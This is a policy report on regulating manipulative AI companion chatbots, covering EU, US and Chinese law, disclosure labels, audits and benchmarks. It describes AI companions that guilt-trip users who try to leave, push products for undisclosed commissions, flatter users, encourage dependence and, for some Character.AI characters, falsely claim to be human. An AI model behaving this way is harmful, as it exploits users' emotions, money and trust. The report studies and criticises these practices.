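Auditors would need a company's records to answer most of those questions, and few companies would hand them over unless a law required it. In the European Union and the United States, the rules aimed most directly at guilt trips protect minors, while adults mostly get disclosures. Undisclosed commissions are easier to challenge because consumer law already covers hidden advertising. There is fairly good evidence that a plain goodbye from the companion lets people leave, but much less evidence for the labels and reminders that many of these laws rely on.

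### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright and has applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation, and a system breaks it only if all of the following are true:

1. **Technique:** the system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
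2. **Distortion:** the aim or effect is to change people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. **Decision:** people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. **Harm:** the decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on these terms don't bind courts, but regulators are likely to follow them. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 24* calls the Commission's interpretation notably broad and stresses that each case needs its own assessment.

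The guidelines also cover a system that learned to manipulate people because its training rewarded it, even though the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. A company therefore can't escape the ban just by showing that nobody scripted the behaviour. Psychological and financial harm count as well as physical harm, and the assessment includes how severe and lasting the harm is and how many people it affects. One example in the guidelines is an AI companion that uses emotional cues to create attachment and addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to suicidal behaviour.

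Wren's guilt-laden goodbye could well count as a manipulative technique. Distortion is harder to prove, because a user who knows that Wren is software and stays a little longer out of politeness may be making an informed decision. Harm is the weakest part of the case. If the goodbye kept Dana 26 seconds longer every night, as in the farewell experiment, she would lose about 2.6 hours a year. A regulator would need evidence that attached users lose far more time, or that such messages lead to something worse, such as self-harm.

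The evidence of distortion is stronger for the undisclosed commission on the gummies. In the Princeton bookshop, the share of people choosing a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them. But Wren's company could argue that leaving out a fact is not a deceptive technique, and that wasting $20 on gummies is not significant harm. A regulator could reply that the Act also counts harm to groups, and that a million such purchases cost people $20 million. The case would be much clearer if a user stopped taking prescribed medicine because Wren had recommended a supplement instead.

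Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerability, but only vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The guidelines treat loneliness as something anyone can experience, so it doesn't qualify on its own, and tiredness presumably doesn't either.

The hidden commission is easier to challenge under consumer law. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats concealing a commercial purpose as misleading if it is likely to affect what the average consumer buys, and doesn't require significant harm. The AI Act's preamble says that ordinary advertising isn't manipulation in itself, but only if it complies with other laws.

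### When reading emotions is illegal

The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but it doesn't ban them in companions. It defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. The rules on emotion recognition would therefore apply if Wren detected exhaustion in Dana's voice, but not if it detected it from the word "exhausted" in her message. Where the rules applied, the company would have to tell Dana that it was using such a system.

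These rules therefore don't cover the most useful evidence a text companion has of a user's mood. They also don't require the company to disclose how it uses the emotions it infers, such as to time a product recommendation.

### What the EU has proposed

In November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and national governments have yet to take positions, and that the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

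The proposal would make it easier to challenge a chatbot's attempt to make users feel guilty for leaving. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that continuing to use a service would count as a commercial decision. A regulator therefore wouldn't have to show that Dana bought anything. Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, again without a test of significant harm. However, it is unclear whether a chatbot's sentences count as part of an interface.

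Another article deals with features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including some AI interactions. 张 (2026) reports in *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* that a draft of the proposal covered AI that simulates a personal relationship to keep people talking. Companies would have to let adults switch such features off.

*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) criticises this approach. The Commission considered having companies turn these features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models. Among people who supported EU action in the Commission's consultation, 58% wanted users to opt in. Defaults matter because they are among the few nudges that may have large effects. If Wren's clinginess is on by default, many users will probably never find the setting that turns it off.

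The proposal also revises the test for vulnerable consumers. People would count as vulnerable if a misfortune or circumstance was grave enough to impair their judgment. This could include bereavement, but might not include having slept only four hours. The Commission's preferred option had included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on personalised advertising leaves it out.

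The Commission proposed the KIDS Act for children in September 2026. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that companions and general chatbots accessible to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they also could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except for safety. The proposal does not expressly cover how developers train their models, although training can produce the behaviour it is meant to prevent.

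### American state laws

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that twelve states had passed by September 2026. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Ten also protect minors, generally with measures against emotional manipulation and against features designed to maximise engagement. New York passed a second law in October.

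| Law | In force | Main duties of operators | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Disclose the AI if users could mistake it for a human; have a suicide protocol; remind known minors every three hours to take a break | No ban on guilt trips |
| New York, Article 47 | November 2025 | Say at the start, and every three hours, that the user isn't talking to a human; have a suicide protocol | No rule on manipulation |
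| New York, S9051B | January 2027 | Withhold twelve kinds of feature from under-18s, including simulated emotions and flattery | Adults who prove their age |
| Washington, HB 2225 | January 2027 | Stop chatbots from claiming to be human; take measures against manipulative engagement techniques used on minors | Guilt trips aimed at adults |

The definitions also determine which products a law covers. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, contrasts California's test, which a system meets if it can satisfy someone's social needs and sustain a relationship, with the one in New York's Article 47. Article 47 applies only to systems that remember users, ask them unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a conversation about personal matters. A companion that never asked such questions could fall outside it.

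Washington's law comes closest to banning the farewells in the audit. Its list of manipulative techniques includes simulating loneliness, guilt or distress when a minor tries to end a conversation or delete an account. The list also covers asking for purchases to maintain the relationship. The strongest tactic in the experiment was a hint that the companion had one more thing to say, which involves no guilt or distress. Whether the law covers that hint may depend on how broadly courts read it.

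An early version of California's bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to use a chatbot more, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. Users harmed by violations of the law can still sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Connecticut is stricter and bans companies from offering minors a companion if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Any company could find this standard difficult to meet because a language model can produce almost any text.

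New York's second law responds to companions that make children feel guilty. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots simulating sadness when young users abandon them. The law also restricts how chatbots use what children confide in them. Operators must treat every user as a minor until they establish otherwise, so adults may have to prove their age to keep the restricted features.

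None of the common requirements that Tobey and colleagues identify would make Wren's company disclose its commission. That falls to general consumer law.

### The Federal Trade Commission and the courts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its guidance requires people who endorse a product to disclose any payment that customers wouldn't expect. Wren's undisclosed commission is therefore a fairly ordinary case of hidden advertising, even though the endorser is software. The guilt-laden goodbye is a harder case, because to call it unfair, the FTC would have to show that it caused substantial injury that users couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

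In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, test for harm to children and use what people tell the chatbots. The FTC issued the orders as part of a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. But it requested the kind of internal evidence that could show whether a company knew what its training had produced.

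Chen and Hiniker describe the FTC's permanent order against Match Group, a dating company that had emotionally baited users with notifications suggesting someone was interested in them. The order restricted deceptive advertising and required clearer disclosures and simpler cancellation. An AI companion's plea is different in an important way because the user usually knows that no human is waiting.

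*AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists settlements in five wrongful-death cases, a €5 million fine in Italy against Replika's developer, and a 67-page complaint that advocacy groups filed with the FTC. The complaint is a request for action, not a ruling, and the Italian fine concerned privacy and age checks rather than manipulation. Pennsylvania's medical board also sued Character.AI's developer in May 2026 over a character that posed as a licensed psychiatrist, which is easier to prove than making someone feel guilty.

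### China's draft rules

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that simulate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. The rules covered adults and came closer than most Western laws to regulating the relationship itself. They prohibited providers from making psychological control, addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. They also banned using "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions, which could cover both the goodbye and gummies examples.

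The draft required services to give users an easy way to leave. When a user asked to stop, by pressing a button or typing certain words, the service had to stop promptly without obstructing them. Services also had to remind users after two hours of continuous use, and get a guardian's consent before minors could use emotional companionship services.

Other parts of the draft would have increased surveillance. Providers would have had to assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene when they found a problem. That requires a detailed model of each user, which a company could also use to choose whom to sell to. The draft limited the use of conversations for training, but a rule that makes companies monitor dependence should limit just as firmly what else they do with the results.

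### Laws on brain data

Several American states protect neural data. California's 2024 law defines it as information generated by measuring activity in the central or peripheral nervous system, and adds it to the sensitive data whose use people can ask businesses to limit. Colorado also treats some neural data as sensitive, and Montana and Connecticut have passed their own laws.

These laws would matter if a companion used an EEG headband, but California's definition of neural data excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. A company could conclude from Dana's messages that she was anxious, lonely and easily persuaded, and those conclusions would not be neural data. General privacy law might still protect them as personal information.

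UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and protection against manipulation, and it also covers data such as eye movements when someone uses them to infer mental states. This scope fits neuromarketing better than a definition limited to the nervous system. But the recommendation isn't legally binding, so it affects companies only in countries that write it into law.

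### Labels, and who should give them

Lawmakers favour labels because they are cheap and leave people free to choose. But "Sponsored" labels barely changed what people chose in the Princeton bookshop. In a 2025 study, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans policy arguments written by AI. Most people believed the label identifying the author as an AI, but it didn't make the arguments significantly less persuasive.

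The wording of a label can matter. In a 2012 experiment with search results, Benjamin Edelman and Duncan Gilchrist found that people clicked about a quarter fewer advertisements when the label read "Paid Advertisement" than when it read "Sponsored Link" or "Ad". A plain statement that Wren's company earns money if Dana buys the gummies might likewise influence her more than a small tag would.

The companion may be the wrong one to tell a user about its conflict of interest. Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain reported in 2013 that people trusted a human adviser's recommendation less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, yet felt more pressure to follow it, because turning it down would have implied that they thought the adviser was biased. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

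Nobody knows whether users feel the same awkwardness with a companion, though many answer its goodbyes politely. A cautious design would put the disclosure in a company notice outside the chat and let Dana buy from a separate page the next day. That would also keep advertising separate from recommendations, as ChatGPT does. Separation works only if the sponsor can't influence the recommendations. Otherwise, Wren could promote gummies in the chat while the labelled advertisement appeared below it.

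### A clean exit

The case for a clean exit, where the companion answers a goodbye with a plain goodbye, is stronger because the farewell experiment tested this directly. Plain goodbyes would prevent the delay that manipulative replies cause, though that delay is less than a minute and a half for people new to the chatbot. Researchers haven't measured how much plain goodbyes would help people who have used a companion for months.

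Being able to leave a subscription easily may matter more than being able to leave a conversation easily. In a 2021 study, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered Americans an identity-theft protection plan. About 11% accepted it through a neutral screen, 26% when the screen made refusing slightly harder, and 42% when refusing took several more steps. The slightly harder version caused little backlash. A companion that pleads with users on the cancellation page could combine emotional pressure with extra steps, so a clean exit should cover deleting the account as well as ending a conversation.

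### Limits on memory

Limiting memory would reduce what a company can exploit, but it may not reduce attachment much, since warmth alone made the chatbot in the steering experiment seem more personal. Memory can also protect people. Roeingh gives the example of a child who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts one evening, and the next day the chatbot has no record of them.

The KIDS Act's safety exception addresses this, but a company would have to store enough data to know when it applies. A narrower rule would let Wren remember Dana's bad nights to support her but forbid the company from using them to sell. Checking that the company kept the two uses separate would require an audit.

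### Keeping minors out

Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. This may protect children who would otherwise form intense attachments, but it depends on the company knowing which users are under 18. Software that estimates age from a face is often wrong by two or three years, so it can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. Checking identity documents is more accurate, but everyone then has to hand over more personal data.

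China's experience with video games suggests that such rules can be hard to enforce. The country restricted minors' playing time in 2019. In 2023, David Zendle and colleagues analysed more than 7 billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had fallen after the restriction. Their data didn't separate children from adults, so the rule may still have changed what some children did. Excluding minors from AI companions also wouldn't protect adults like Dana.

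### Reminding people that it's an AI

Nearly all users already know they are talking to an AI, so reminding them should change little. Telling people this also didn't protect them from flattery. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that reminders could even hurt some isolated people by pointing out that the one who comforts them isn't real. This concern is plausible but needs testing.

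Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked several companions in November 2026 whether they were human, and some Character.AI characters falsely said yes. Many users would recognise this as role-play, but a companion should at least answer truthfully when someone sincerely wants to know, even if the answer doesn't reduce its influence.

Reminders to take a break also have a weak record in gambling. Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths reported in 2015 on an online casino that showed players a message after 1,000 slot games in a row. Only 0.67% stopped after the original message, and 1.39% after a more detailed one. And Dana would never see a reminder set for three hours if she talks to Wren for forty minutes a night.

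### Audits and tests

An outsider can check for manipulative goodbyes fairly easily. Flourish used none in 200 audited conversations. If the true rate were 1.5%, the chance of seeing none would be about 5% (0.985²⁰⁰), so auditors could be fairly confident that the rate was lower. But that conclusion applies only to the kinds of conversation they tested. A system that treats susceptible users differently could pass every test that uses new accounts.

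Requiring audits doesn't guarantee that anyone will see them. New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of certain hiring software since 2023. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The law let employers decide whether their software was covered, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking it. A rule for AI companions would need a clear list of who must comply and an auditor with access to prompts, reward settings and sales deals.

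Developers can also run standard tests before release. DarkBench, which Esben Kran and colleagues published in 2025, has 660 prompts designed to draw out six kinds of undesirable behaviour, including favouring the developer's own products, flattery and trying to retain the user. Other language models judge the replies. The 14 models tested, all now outdated, showed the behaviours in 48% of conversations on average, and individual models ranged from 30% to 61%.

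DarkBench counts it as a problem when a chatbot encourages users to see it as a friend. That makes sense for an assistant, but companions are openly sold as friends. The benchmark's prompts are also single messages, so it can't detect dependence that grows over months. Nor does a high score show that anyone stayed longer or bought more.

INTIMA, a 2025 benchmark from the AI company Hugging Face, is closer to companion use. It has 368 prompts based on how people describe their relationships with AI. All of the models tested encouraged attachment much more often than they set boundaries. In HumaneBench, another 2025 benchmark, about two-thirds of models became actively harmful when told to disregard users' wellbeing. A good score for the underlying model is therefore little evidence of how a companion built on it will behave, unless testers also use the company's own prompt, memory and persona.

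### What developers promise

Some developers publish rules on manipulation. In January 2026, Anthropic released a constitution for its Claude models that tells them not to exploit psychological weaknesses and to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. It suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. This test is close to the hidden-influence account of manipulation. Businesses that build products on Claude can give it a persona, but they can't instruct it to manipulate users against their interests.

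In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The same share of more than a billion weekly users would be at least 1.5 million people. OpenAI also reported that an updated model followed the company's guidelines on emotional reliance in 97% of difficult test conversations, compared with 50% for the previous version.

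That would be a large improvement, but OpenAI wrote the guidelines and chose the conversations itself. The sycophantic GPT-4o update showed that a published rule doesn't prevent a company from releasing a model that breaks it. A companion company can avoid another developer's rules by running a model with downloadable weights.

### The case against strict rules

Strict rules could make companions less helpful. Companions relieve loneliness for a while, perhaps partly through the same warmth that creates attachment. A company worried about fines might make Wren cold and formal, or have it answer every sad message with a hotline number. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns against cutting children off from useful tools and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. State legislators have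 introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills, and small companies may struggle to follow fifty different sets of rules.

Vague wording makes overreaction more likely. Popular AI (2026), in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, asks where encouragement becomes prohibited flattery. Patrick Grady of the think tank ITIF (2026) argues that "addictive design" has no clinical basis and could describe any engaging book or television programme. He is right that time spent is weak evidence of addiction. But a rule against replies that make users feel guilty for leaving doesn't depend on a diagnosis, and a company can test for such replies in an afternoon. The vagueness objection is much stronger against a rule on "emotional dependency" than against one that lists specific replies.

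Some objections are also based on free speech. The US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011, partly because the evidence of harm was weak, and companion companies could make a similar argument about simulated affection. In Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge declined in 2025 to rule at an early stage that a chatbot's output was protected speech, and the case settled without resolving the question. TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* reports that critics have called the plan Orwellian. Requiring companies to disclose commissions raises fewer such concerns, since governments have long regulated advertising.

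Adults may also want what a strict rule would forbid. Someone writing a romance might ask for a jealous character who begs them to stay, and would be annoyed if the character politely said goodnight. A company could allow this by making plain goodbyes the default and letting adults turn on a clingier character after a clear explanation. The request should come from the user, though, without a companion like Wren suggesting it at 11:40 p.m.
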